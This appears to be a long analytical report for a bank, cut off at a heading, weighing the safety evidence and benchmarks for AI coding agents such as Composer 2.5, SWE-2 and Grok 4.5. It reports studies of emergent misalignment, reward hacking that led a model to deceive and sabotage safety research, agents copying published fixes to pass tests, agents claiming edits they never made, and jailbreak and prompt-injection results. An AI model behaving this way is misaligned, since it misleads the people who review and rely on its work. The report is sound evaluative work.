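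A search of the report's main text, excluding the appendices, on 4 December 2026 found no tests of refusals, misuse or prompt injection. At least one outside safety evaluation of Kimi K2.5 exists, but any such evaluation covers only the model before Cursor retrained it.

Moonshot's description of its training isn't very reassuring either. For open-ended work, it used reward models that judge qualities such as helpfulness, relevance, level of detail, appearance and strict instruction following. The examples don't include refusing harmful requests, although the list may be incomplete. Kimi K2.5 scored 75.6% on AdvancedIF, a test of instruction following, compared with 63.1% for Opus 4.5. That skill is useful in a coding agent, but a model that has it may still be bad at telling whose instructions it should follow.

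Moonshot also trained its models to be brief. When it tried its method on an earlier model, K2 Thinking, the output shrank by 25 to 30% with little effect on performance, and repeated checks became much less common. Moonshot regards those checks as redundant, and most of them probably were. Cursor's later penalty for effort also pushed a model from the same family toward brevity.

Other tests cover relatives of Kimi K2.5:

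| Model | Tester | Result | Connection to Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | SPLX | 1.55% on security in its raw form | Moonshot built Kimi K2.5 on it |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI | 50.5% on CVE-Bench, 40.0% on Cybench | Moonshot used its answers to train Kimi K2.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot, in *Kimi K2.5* | 41.3 on CyberGym | The base model |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI / CAISI (2026) | 32% on ExploitBench | A later and larger model |

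SPLX is a security vendor, so it has a commercial interest in finding problems. In its tests, Kimi K2 did better after SPLX hardened it, but still worse than Claude 4 with no protective prompt. The score may be a poor guide to Composer 2.5, because that model has had two further rounds of training by two companies and runs in a product with its own instructions.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and found it weaker at hacking than GPT-5, which scored 65.6% on CVE-Bench and 73.5% on Cybench. CAISI also found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English. A model's behavior can therefore depend heavily on the language of the question, so testing only in English could miss a problem.

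The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 may overstate the model's danger to a well-defended company, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Conclusions about Kimi K3 also can't be applied to its predecessor with much confidence.

None of the results in the table covers planted instructions, which the bank asked about. CAISI does test other models for this, under the name agent hijacking. It found GLM-5.2, from another Chinese developer, potentially more robust against hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. CAISI also warns that people who host any such model themselves can get around its safeguards. When Cursor copies the parameters, it also doesn't get any filters that Moonshot runs on its own service.

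Coding-tool companies can't count on government test results arriving in time. A former State Department official, writing in Just Security, calls American testing of Chinese models "slow and sporadic". CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results were not published for months. The official cites the Kimi K3 assessment as evidence that governments can publish within days. Composer 2.5 had been on sale for two months by the time of that assessment.

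### What further training does to safety behavior

Even a thorough safety test of a base model may stop being valid once someone trains the model further. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues took chat models that refused harmful requests and trained them further on a small number of harmful examples. The models then complied with many kinds of harmful requests. Training on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the refusals, though less severely. The second result is more relevant to Composer 2.5, because Cursor presumably wasn't trying to make its model harmful.

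Jan Betley and colleagues found an effect now called emergent misalignment. They trained models to answer with code that contained security vulnerabilities, then asked them about unrelated subjects (*Re-Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). The models also gave malicious advice and acted deceptively (*Follow the Gradient*, 2026). The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

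Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the prompts presented as educational. Neither had the same effect, so extra training on code doesn't by itself make a model malicious. The results also suggest that the insecure code alone wasn't the cause. It seems to matter that the model gave people vulnerable code when they hadn't asked for it.

Composer's training could contain something similar by accident. A test suite can easily miss a security hole, and if that happened often, Cursor would be rewarding the model for answering innocent requests with insecure code. But Betley and colleagues used only vulnerable examples, whereas most of Composer's rewarded code is presumably fine, and a few bad examples in a large mixture may have no effect.

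Researchers disagree about why the effect occurs. According to the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, narrow fine-tuning "erodes" safety alignment. Wang and colleagues (2026), whose work *Follow the Gradient* summarizes, offer a different explanation. They found that models trained on different kinds of bad behavior ended up with a similar internal representation of general misalignment. They argue that this general solution is more stable and fits the training data better than a narrow one. If so, a model may learn to behave badly in general more easily than it learns a single bad habit.

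If erosion is the main problem, then the amount of training matters, and Cursor's own training used most of Composer 2.5's computing power. If the general representation matters more, then the main concern is what Cursor rewarded, because training on a few rewarded cheats could be worse than training on a large amount of harmless code. Both explanations could be true.

In November 2025, Anthropic published the experiment closest to Composer's situation. It gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained the model with reinforcement learning in real coding environments that Anthropic knew were open to those cheats. When the model learned to cheat, it also began to reason deceptively about its goals, cooperate with malicious characters, and try to sabotage safety research when working as a coding agent, though Anthropic hadn't trained it to do any of these.

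Standard safety training with chat-style prompts made the model behave well in conversations, but some of the misbehavior remained when it worked as an agent. Chat tests of a base model may therefore miss such problems. Anthropic also found a simple remedy. When it told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, the model still cheated, but the broader misbehavior mostly went away. How the model interprets its cheating seems to affect whether it misbehaves in other ways.

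Anthropic's experiment does not show that Composer 2.5 is secretly malicious. Anthropic deliberately taught its model to cheat, using tricks that could fake a success. The two tricks that Cursor reported recovered information, and Composer still had to write working code. Anthropic also started from a model without normal safety training, while Moonshot had already post-trained the version of Kimi K2.5 that it released. The experiment makes Cursor's missing numbers more important, because how often Composer cheated, and whether it earned a reward for it, could affect its behavior well outside the training tasks.

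Further training can also make a model safer. In Cognition's small test, SWE-1.7 refused a surveillance request that its base model had accepted every time.

### Which results could carry over

The defense works better for some risks than for others. A test of the base model's knowledge about viruses would probably still be a good guide after Cursor's further training, because rebuilding deleted features doesn't teach a model virology. Moonshot's main text contains no such test, but Cursor could reasonably cite a good one if it existed.

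Hacking ability is different because it overlaps with what Cursor was training. Kimi K2.5 scored 50.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, and Cursor reports 69.3% for Composer 2.5. The setups may differ, but such a large gain makes it likely that the model also got better at hacking. The 41.3 that Moonshot reported for Kimi K2.5 on CyberGym, a hacking benchmark, is therefore more likely to understate Composer 2.5's ability than overstate it. Cursor could check this by running CyberGym on Composer 2.5.

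The bank mostly cares about how the agent tends to behave, such as whether it follows planted instructions, deletes files or falsely reports that work is finished. These tendencies depend on the harness and on what the training rewarded, and Cursor changed both. For these risks, tests of the base model are useful mainly for comparison.

That comparison requires running the same safety test on Kimi K2.5 and Composer 2.5 in the same harness. Cursor's launch post and product page don't include such a test, and neither does the main text of Moonshot's report. Anyone with enough hardware can download Kimi K2.5 and test it. Composer 2.5 is hard for outsiders to test because Cursor offers it only in its own products and can change the model between trials.

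The test wouldn't need to be enormous. Suppose that Kimi K2.5 obeys planted instructions with probability *p*₁ and Composer 2.5 with probability *p*₂. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, Cursor would need roughly

*n* = 7.84 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

independent trials of each model. If the true rates were 10% and 15%, that comes to about 680 trials per model, or 1,360 in total. Cursor's training platform can start that many virtual machines in about three seconds. The attempts themselves would take longer, and someone would have to write a varied set of attacks, but the computing cost would be tiny compared with the cost of training the model.

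## CursorBench and FrontierCode: benchmarks built by the seller

Cursor and Cognition publish far more about how well their models program than about how the models misbehave. Many of the scores come from the companies' own tests, Cursor's CursorBench and Cognition's FrontierCode. Each company chooses the tasks, runs its own model and its competitors' models, and decides what counts as a good answer. This is an obvious conflict of interest, but the companies also have good reasons to distrust the public tests, and their own are better in some respects.

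### The trouble with public tests

The best-known public coding tests belong to the SWE-bench family. According to OpenAI, the original 2023 version took bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects that had already fixed the bugs. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write a patch. Hidden tests check that the bug is gone and that everything else still works. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these tasks and kept the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

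This design's weakness is that the answers are already public. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced in February that the company was abandoning the test. Jain (2026), in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, cites OpenAI's findings that leading models could reproduce the official fixes from memory and that nearly 60% of the unsolved problems had faulty tests. OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model kept failing over 64 runs, so the faulty ones come to about 80 tasks, or one in six of the full set.

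OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then audited that too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. In one task, the prompt specifies a single space at the start of a line, but the hidden test requires two. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

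The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must be passing broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the test. Some broken tasks have such weak tests that an incomplete fix passes. On others, the model may have remembered the official fix or looked it up.

Jain's audit of Opus 4.8 found that in 63% of its successful attempts, the model had retrieved the fix, usually from the public web, instead of working it out. NIST calls this solution contamination, meaning that the agent uses information that wouldn't be available in the real situation the test imitates.

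Cursor also complains that public tests specify too much. Programmers often make vague requests that have several good answers. A public test either rejects some of those answers or adds so much detail to the prompt that the model no longer has to work out what the user wants.

These are strong arguments for better tests, but they don't show that the tests should be private. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Pro because it could read the tasks. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, found agents exploiting the same kind of leak and published a repaired copy that hides the project's history and blocks network access (*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*). Outsiders can't audit or repair CursorBench in this way.

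### How CursorBench works

Cursor builds CursorBench's tasks from its own engineers' sessions. Its Cursor Blame tool traces finished code back to the request that led an agent to write it. The request becomes the prompt and the code becomes the reference answer. Many of the tasks come from Cursor's private code, so the answers are unlikely to be in other developers' training data.

CursorBench tasks are large and their prompts are short. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the median task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages. The median prompt is 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 for public tests. One prompt, described in Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, is just an error trace and the word "fix". In another, the user complains that a program reports failure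 even though its second and third attempts succeeded. To find the cause, a bug in a build tool, the agent has to compare the code with production logs full of unrelated warnings.

These tasks seem much closer to a programmer's daily work than tidy bug reports are. But Cursor Blame starts from code that an engineer kept, so the benchmark presumably leaves out requests where the agent failed so badly that the engineer threw everything away. The tasks also reflect how Cursor's staff work on Cursor's code, which may be quite different from a bank's twenty-year-old payment system.

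Because a vague request has many acceptable answers, Cursor has AI agents grade the results. It runs every model several times in Cursor's own harness, on the same platform it uses for training, and averages the scores. When checked on 4 December 2026, the technical report, Jain's post and a copy of the leaderboard from 8 November did not give the number of tasks, the name of the grading model or the graders' error rate. Outsiders can inspect two sample tasks and the published results.

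The leaderboard now lists each model's score, average cost, tokens and steps at each effort setting. This is more informative than the results Cursor published with Composer 1, which showed only the best model in each class.

*When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026) describes CursorBench as an internal quality-control tool that now serves product marketing. This origin is partly reassuring, since a company that uses a test to improve its product wants the test to be accurate. But it also means Cursor has been using this test to guide the development of its models all along.

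Anthropic calls Cursor an "unusually neutral judge" because it sells every major developer's models alongside its own. Cursor has a reason to tell its customers which model works best, but it also earns money from Composer. Nate Schmidt, the engineer who maintains the scorecard, is listed as a Composer contributor in the technical report. Anthropic itself sells its models through Cursor.

### How FrontierCode works

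Cognition's benchmark measures whether a project's maintainer would accept the agent's patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. The projects' own maintainers wrote the tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. The full set is called Extended, the hardest 100 tasks are Main, and the hardest 50 are Diamond.

Cognition checks a patch in several ways:

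- It runs hidden tests of whether the patch solves the problem.
- It runs the project's own build and style checks.
- It runs the tests that the agent wrote on the original, broken code, where they should fail. A test that passes there can't detect the bug.
- It checks that the patch stays within the files and the number of lines that the job requires.
- A language model reviews the quality of the code.

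The maintainer marks some criteria as blockers, meaning flaws that would stop the patch from being merged. If *B* is 1 when the patch clears every blocker and 0 otherwise, the score is in effect

*B* × (Σᵢ *wᵢcᵢ*) / (Σᵢ *wᵢ*)

where *cᵢ* is 1 if the patch meets criterion *i* and *wᵢ* is the weight of that criterion.

A blocker can be subtle. In one task, the agent must create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. For multi-line warnings, Opus 4.8 sends the first line through the new function and prints the rest the old way. The output is identical, but the patch fails because it would break if someone later changed where warnings go. Maintainers do reject patches for reasons like this, so the rule is defensible, but a score can depend heavily on what one maintainer considers disqualifying.

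Cognition worked hard to catch bad grading. The person who writes each task tries to pass it with a deliberately bad solution, then checks whether a valid but unusual one fails. When a good solution differs only superficially from the reference solution, such as in a function's name, a language model edits the tests to fit. This avoids unfair failures, though a bad edit could let a wrong solution pass.

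Lu and colleagues claim that FrontierCode's false positive rate is 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's, meaning that it accepts far fewer wrong solutions. Elsewhere in the post, they apply the 81% figure to all grading errors and compare FrontierCode with "other leading benchmarks". A large improvement is plausible either way, but readers can't check it because Cognition keeps the tasks private.

Keeping the tasks private protects FrontierCode less than it protects CursorBench, because FrontierCode's projects are public. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the revised version gives a score of zero to any run flagged for using a source that contains the solution. Cognition evidently thinks agents can find some of the answers online.

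The choice of subset also affects how close two models look. In June, Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on Extended and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 37%. Kimi's score was about 71% of Opus's on Extended, 47% on Main and 28% on Diamond. When Cognition added two open-weight models to its products that month, it advertised their Extended scores and placed them in a "competitive tier" with Opus 4.8 (Cognition's *Kimi K2.7 and GLM 5.2 Now Available in Devin Desktop and CLI* (2026)). Extended may be the right subset for a customer with ordinary bugs, but it also makes the gap look smallest.

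### What Composer 2 gained over its base model

Cursor's technical report has scores for Composer 2 and its base model, Kimi K2.5, on three tests. For the public tests, it also gives Moonshot's own figures for Kimi K2.5.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0% | 61.3% | 25.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, both in Cursor's harness | 65.1% | 73.7% | 8.6 |
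| SWE-bench Multilingual, Moonshot's figure for Kimi | 73.0% | 73.7% | 0.7 |
| Terminal-Bench, both in Cursor's harness | 47.3% | 61.7% | 14.4 |
| Terminal-Bench, Moonshot's figure for Kimi | 50.8% | 61.7% | 10.9 |

Cursor's training added either 25 points or less than one point, depending on the test and who ran the base model. There are at least three explanations, and all may be partly true.

Kimi K2.5 scores 7.9 points lower on SWE-bench Multilingual in Cursor's harness than in Moonshot's. GLM-5 scores 6.4 points lower in Cursor's harness, and Opus 4.6 scores 2.0 lower. Composer 2 has an advantage because it learned Cursor's tools during training. If the harness also lowers Kimi K2.5's CursorBench score by 7.9 points, Composer 2's lead over it there would be 17.4 points after adjusting for that. The harness alone therefore probably can't explain the result, unless it lowers Kimi's score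 much more on long tasks. Learning the harness also benefits Cursor's customers, who use Composer only in Cursor.

CursorBench may be the better measure, with SWE-bench Multilingual too crude to show the difference. In Cursor's harness, the seven models from other developers score between 65.1% and 76.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual, but between 36.0% and 63.9% on CursorBench. A straight line fitted to their scores rises about 1.7 points on CursorBench for every point on SWE-bench Multilingual. Composer 2's 8.6-point gain on SWE-bench Multilingual would therefore predict a gain of about 15 points on CursorBench, which leaves about 10 points of its actual 25.3-point gain unexplained.

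But a line fitted to seven models is rough. GPT-5.2, which Cursor didn't train, scores about 10 points higher on CursorBench than the line predicts. A gap of that size could therefore reflect an ordinary difference between the tests.

Cursor chose its reinforcement learning problems to match how people use its product, and CursorBench comes from the same product. Cursor claims that the benchmark completely avoids contamination from training data. That may well be true of the exact tasks, but Composer could still have learned the style of request, the tools and the kind of answer that Cursor's engineers prefer.

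Cursor also measured CursorBench scores throughout training. If it used them to decide which rewards to keep or when to stop, it was fitting the model to the benchmark, even if it never trained on the benchmark's tasks. Composer would then have a lead on CursorBench that shrinks or disappears on other benchmarks, and the scores roughly match this pattern. Composer 2 beats Opus 4.6 on CursorBench, 61.3% to 58.2%, but loses on SWE-bench Multilingual, 73.7% to 75.8%, with both models in Cursor's harness. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 was third behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on several independent coding benchmarks but ahead of both on CursorBench at default settings.

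The same pattern would appear if CursorBench were better at measuring what Cursor's users need. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to collect similarly vague requests from engineers at other companies and run both models in more than one harness.

Scores on the public test can also mislead, because models can look up published fixes. When Jain blocked access to those fixes, Composer 2.5's score on SWE-bench Multilingual fell from 79.2% to 71.6%, and it dropped from ninth to last among the 18 model settings he lists. If Composer 2 also used published fixes, they could account for most of its 8.6-point gain over Kimi K2.5, although Kimi K2.5 may have used some too.

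Composer 2 is very probably a better coding agent than Kimi K2.5. Its gain on Terminal-Bench supports this, and remains above 10 points even against Moonshot's own figure. But the 25.3-point gain mostly measures how much better Composer 2 is at the work Cursor's engineers do in Cursor's editor. The bank would need a trial on its own code to see how much better Composer 2 is there.

### A moving benchmark

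Cursor revises CursorBench every few months so that it stays hard and matches what people ask agents to do. Version 3.0 had editing, refactoring and bug-fixing tasks. Version 3.1, from May 2026, added planning, code review and other work, and changed how Cursor grades some edits. Version 3.2 added instruction following and advanced tool use, and version 4.0 added long projects. This is sensible maintenance, but it makes the Composer line look very strange:

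| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 | 38.0% (version 3) | 56.9% | 40.0% |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2% (version 3) | 65.9% | 47.9% |
| Composer 2 | 61.3% (version 3) | 73.7% | 61.7% |
| Composer 2.5 | 27.7% (version 4.0) | 79.2% | 69.3% |

Composer 2.5 didn't lose half its ability. The tasks got harder, and Jain warns readers to compare scores only within one version.

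Cursor launched Composer 2.5 with a chart of its scores on version 3.1. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, describes these scores as the basis of Cursor's claim to quality. In the 8 November copy of the version 4.0 leaderboard, Composer 2.5 is in row 73 of 81, and it ranks last of 19 models when each is counted at its best setting. Many of the others are newer, so this isn't surprising. But the table doesn't include Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, the models that Composer 2.5 beat on version 3.1, so readers can't tell whether it still beats them on the harder tasks. Cursor could fix this by keeping a few old models on the leaderboard for each new version.

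The price argument had also weakened by then. Composer 2.5 cost $0.68 per task on version 4.0, while Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 at high effort scored 42.3% for $0.32 per task.

The table ranks Cursor's own model last, which is good evidence against crude favoritism, though Composer 2.5 could have had a subtler advantage when it was new. The next comparison may already need another footnote, because LLMReference's *CursorBench* (2026) describes its 16 November snapshot of version 4.0 as historical.

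FrontierCode has the same problem. Cognition's leaderboard now shows version 2.0, but SWE-2's launch scores come from version 1.1 and those in Cognition's June post come from the original version.

### SWE-2 and Fable 5.1

Cognition's main claim for SWE-2 is that it scored 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1 Main, against 50.9% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, at a much lower cost. The 0.9-point gap is almost certainly too small to mean anything.

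Cognition runs each model five times on each task, so a score on Main is an average of 500 attempts. Suppose that the scores of attempts at the same task have a standard deviation of 0.3. The average then has a standard error of

0.3 / √500 ≈ 0.013

or 1.3 points. The standard error of the difference between two models is larger, about 1.9 points, so luck could easily produce a gap of 0.9 in either direction. A different choice of 100 tasks would add more uncertainty.

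Cognition also reports each model's score at its best-scoring effort level. If a model had five equally good levels, picking the highest score would add about 1.5 points by luck. Real effort levels differ, so the effect should be smaller, but it still slightly favors models with more settings.

The harness may matter more than either effect. According to Epoch AI, Cognition runs models in various harnesses, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and its own Devin. This avoids Cursor's problem of testing every model in software that only one of them trained in. But if SWE-2 ran in Devin and Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, the result compares two products as much as two models. That is fine for a customer choosing between the products, but less useful for judging the models themselves.

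Cognition's work on its benchmark also overlapped with its model training. Pan and Baronio, who co-wrote FrontierCode, led the post on SWE-1.7's training. Since SWE-1.5, Cognition has graded training attempts with software tests and written criteria for code quality, much as it grades FrontierCode. SWE-2 might therefore be especially good at satisfying this kind of grader, even if it was never trained on a FrontierCode task.

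It is fair to say that SWE-2 is about as good as Fable 5.1 on Cognition's test. The 64% saving is more impressive, but it depends on which model SWE-2 is compared with. Twelve days after Cognition launched SWE-2, Anthropic released Opus 5.5. On CursorBench 4.0, Opus 5.5 at medium effort scored slightly higher than Fable 5.1 at maximum effort, 52.5% to 51.8%, and cost 83% less per task. Cognition couldn't have included Opus 5.5 in its launch post, but a customer who read the post in October would have seen an outdated price comparison.

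### Few independent runs

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, lists both benchmarks on its website. It copies the CursorBench results from Cursor's leaderboard and the FrontierCode results from Cognition's, so the listings don't independently confirm those results. It marks FrontierCode 1.1 "Not enough info".

A search on 4 December 2026 found outside results for Composer 2.5 only in the independent benchmarks where it came third and in the Superconductor ranking. It found no independent tests of SWE-2. For the older models, Aigazine lists SWE-bench Pro scores of 51.7% for the SWE-1.6 preview and 40.1% for SWE-1.5. The test is public, but the scores probably come from Cognition, because they match the improvement it announced.

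Digital Applied argues that a company that controls the tasks, the number of attempts and the harness can't offer the independence that makes SWE-bench Verified trustworthy. It is right that such a company can't offer independence, but its view of SWE-bench Verified was already out of date, since OpenAI had abandoned that benchmark three months earlier. Independence also doesn't determine whether a benchmark is good.

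A sensible compromise would be for the seller to keep the tasks secret but let someone else run the benchmark. Cognition has taken a step toward this by offering to evaluate other developers' models on FrontierCode, which helps those developers, but it still runs the test itself.

### Harm

Neither benchmark measures whether an agent does damage. FrontierCode comes closer because it penalizes patches that change files they shouldn't or break existing features. A maintainer can presumably also make a security hole a blocker. But these checks cover only the finished patch, so an agent that deleted a folder outside the project or sent a password to a stranger could still get full marks if it then wrote an excellent patch.

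The rule on unfair internet use in version 1.1 does cover the agent's conduct during a run, but it scores cheating as zero, so a model that cheats on a tenth of the tasks gets the same score as one that honestly fails them. Cognition presumably has the number of flagged runs for each model, and the bank would learn more from it than from the difference between 50.0% and 50.9%.

CursorBench's published scores also measure correctness. In one sample task, the agent has to read 954 files of chat responses and count how many contain a certain bug. Any of those files could carry a planted instruction, the attack the bank asked about, but Cursor's published description of the task covers only getting the count right.

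## Grok 4.5: the model card that came after Cursor joined forces with SpaceXAI

Cursor has helped train one family of models that comes with model cards. The first was Grok 4.5, which Cursor made with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, formerly xAI. SpaceXAI released the model on 8 July 2026, and its card is dated 14 July. The card includes hacking and biology scores, which Cursor's documents on Composer lack. But it has no test of planted instructions, the bank's main concern, although xAI had published one for earlier Grok models.

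### The purchase and the release

In April 2026 SpaceX announced that it could buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay $10 billion to "work together", according to WTOP (2026). The deal also included a partnership to speed up model training, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Cursor on $60 Billion Acquisition by SpaceX* (2026). SpaceX exercised its option to buy Cursor on 16 June. The purchase took effect on 14 August, according to Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026).

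Cursor was still a separate company when Grok 4.5 came out. Axios' *Scoop* describes the model as SpaceXAI's first since acquiring Cursor, but Peers, in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*, more accurately calls Cursor a "soon-to-be subsidiary". The card is weak evidence of any change in Cursor's policy, because SpaceXAI published it a month before the purchase closed.

SpaceXAI apparently released Grok 4.5 without a model card. The newsletter *Model Drop* found none the day after the release, and Forkast also reported that there was none. As of 4 December 2026, no version from before 14 July had turned up. Programmers on every Cursor plan could therefore use the model for six days without a card to consult. *Model Drop* advised against using it for "any regulated workload that needs a model card to clear review", which would probably include the bank's.

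xAI had been late before. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, described the same problem on 17 July 2025. The available version of xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has the date 20 August.

The purchase gave Cursor's customers another reason to care about Grok's documentation. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it wouldn't supply future models to Cursor. It said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because Musk's companies had violated contracts before. Customers who lose access to OpenAI's newest models may well turn to Grok.

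### A card about capabilities

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) states that its "primary purpose" is to detail the model's capabilities. Three months earlier, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) had opened with a promise to assess Grok 4.20's "safety profile", with malicious use and loss of control as the main risks.

In the newer card, about ten pages cover coding, office work, AI research and search, and about eight cover safety. Most of the coding charts compare Grok 4.5 with its rivals. The safety sections after the hacking tests give results for Grok 4.5 alone, so readers can't tell whether a 1.1% rate of compliance with harmful requests is good.

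SpaceXAI also treats the ability to do AI research purely as a selling point. Its internal test has 29 tasks from its engineers' work, such as debugging training infrastructure and finding reward hacking in training runs. OpenAI and Anthropic measure similar abilities to decide whether a model has become dangerous, but SpaceXAI gives no score that it would consider a safety concern.

### Hacking scores and a corrected chart

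Grok 4.5 scored 80.4% with its safeguards off on CyberGym, a test of known software vulnerabilities. That is about twice what Kimi K2.5 scored when Moonshot ran the test. Testing without safeguards is the right choice here because it shows what an attacker could get from the model after bypassing them.

The original chart lists Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at 0.0%, and a footnote explains that the model refused every task. The chart therefore compares Grok 4.5's ability with Opus 4.8's willingness. SpaceXAI fixed this in a revision dated 20 July, which uses Anthropic's own figure of 78.1% and cuts Grok 4.5's lead from 80 points to 2.3. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) lists Grok 4.5's score as 79.0% without explaining the change, which reduces the lead to less than one point.

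HackerBench, which SpaceXAI built itself, tests the safeguards. It mixes requests that a model should refuse with harmless ones that it should complete. Every model ran with its normal safeguards on:

| Model | Complied with harmful or dual-use requests | Refused harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 7.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 1.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 22.8% | 0.0% |

Grok 4.5 did better than GPT-5.5 on both measures and matched Opus 4.8 on harmless requests. But SpaceXAI also uses HackerBench to check how well it has calibrated its safeguards, so they may fit the test better than they fit real traffic. Refusing "dual-use" requests also isn't always the better result, because they can come from people with good reasons, such as the bank's own security testers.

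SpaceXAI doesn't give the number of requests either. If a model refuses none of *n* harmless requests, its true refusal rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. GPT-5.5's 1.1% would match one refusal in about 90 requests. With no refusals in 90 requests, Grok 4.5's true rate could be over 3%.

### A biology threshold without a number

Grok 4.5 scored 65.5% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory experiments using text and images. It scored 90.9% on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone misuse biology. On both tests, a higher score means more potential for harm.

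SpaceXAI concludes that the model has "solid but sub-threshold dual-use knowledge" and would give limited help to someone already trained. Neither version of the card states the threshold.

The threshold matters because these scores are high. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex lists median expert scores of 22.1% on similar virology questions and 42% on repairing lab protocols. Grok 4.5 scored 87.0% on a protocol-repair test. The questions and grading may differ between companies. Answering questions about experiments is also much easier than carrying them out, so Grok 4.5 may well be of limited use to a would-be attacker. But any threshold above these scores must be far above what most experts achieve, and SpaceXAI should have published it.

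A threshold may exist elsewhere. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) sets quantitative thresholds, but the Grok 4.5 card never refers to it.

SpaceXAI also changed its account of how it ran WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. In the original card, it said it measured the scores with safeguards on. In the revision, it said the safeguards were off, yet the scores are identical. Either one description was wrong or the safeguards made no difference to the scores.

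### Jailbreaks

SpaceXAI tested Grok 4.5 against a large, regularly updated collection of jailbreaks. The model complied with 0.73% of the requests it should have refused. At that rate, an attacker would need 95 independent attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attackers can probably do much better than an average over many jailbreaks suggests, because the average includes plenty that hardly ever work and an attacker needs only one that does. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, an outside comparison of four models, ranks Grok 4.5 as the most vulnerable.

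The bank also can't answer its question from the jailbreak test, because SpaceXAI didn't put attacks in files or web pages that the agent reads. It put them in the user's message or the system message, where a company gives the model its standing instructions.

### Claims about work the agent never did

Of the card's tests, FalseClaimBench is the most useful to programmers. SpaceXAI compares what the agent says it did with the actual state of the files, looking for edits, fixes or commands that the agent reported but never carried out. Grok 4.5 scored 84.0%, Opus 4.8 scored 59.0% and GLM 5.2 scored 38.0%. GPT-5.5 scored 65.0% in the original card, but SpaceXAI left it out of the revised card without explanation.

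The revision defines the score as the percentage of reports that are entirely true, so about one report in six from Grok 4.5 contained something false. The rate in ordinary work may be lower if SpaceXAI chose tasks that tempt an agent to exaggerate. Still, the revision directly addresses whether final messages are honest, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex doesn't.

SpaceXAI's other honesty figures look less impressive beside outside tests. The company reports that Grok 4.5 made unsupported claims in 0.98% of answers to factual questions. *Model Drop* cites a 54% hallucination rate measured by the testing company Artificial Analysis, up from 25% for the previous Grok. The newsletter takes this to mean that Grok 4.5 is more likely to make up an answer when it lacks the right one. SpaceXAI tested for a different problem, so both figures could be right.

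The same newsletter reports that Grok 4.5 averaged 0.63 guardrail violations per task across 657 simulated office tasks, compared with 0.55 for Opus 4.8. The bank would probably learn more from this comparison than from the card's refusal results, because it concerns how an agent behaves during ordinary work.

### The missing agent tests

When checked on 4 December 2026, neither version of the card had a section on prompt injection through tool outputs or on destructive actions, and both omissions are serious for a coding agent.

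xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports attack success rates of 5% and 1% on AgentDojo, a public prompt-injection test that plants instructions in the data an agent's tools return. xAI used AgentDojo again for Grok 4.20 in April 2026. Three months later, the company left AgentDojo results out of the Grok 4.5 card, although it was selling the model mainly for coding and other agent work. It may have run the test without publishing the score, or it may not have run it.

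The refusal tests use prompts that SpaceXAI describes as typical of consumer chat, but Grok 4.5 wasn't yet available in SpaceXAI's consumer apps when the card came out. The company states that the results also apply to Grok Build, its own coding agent, but doesn't make the same claim about Cursor. It also writes that the model "may be augmented" with filters, so Cursor's customers can't tell whether the filters apply to them.

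### Trillions of tokens from Cursor

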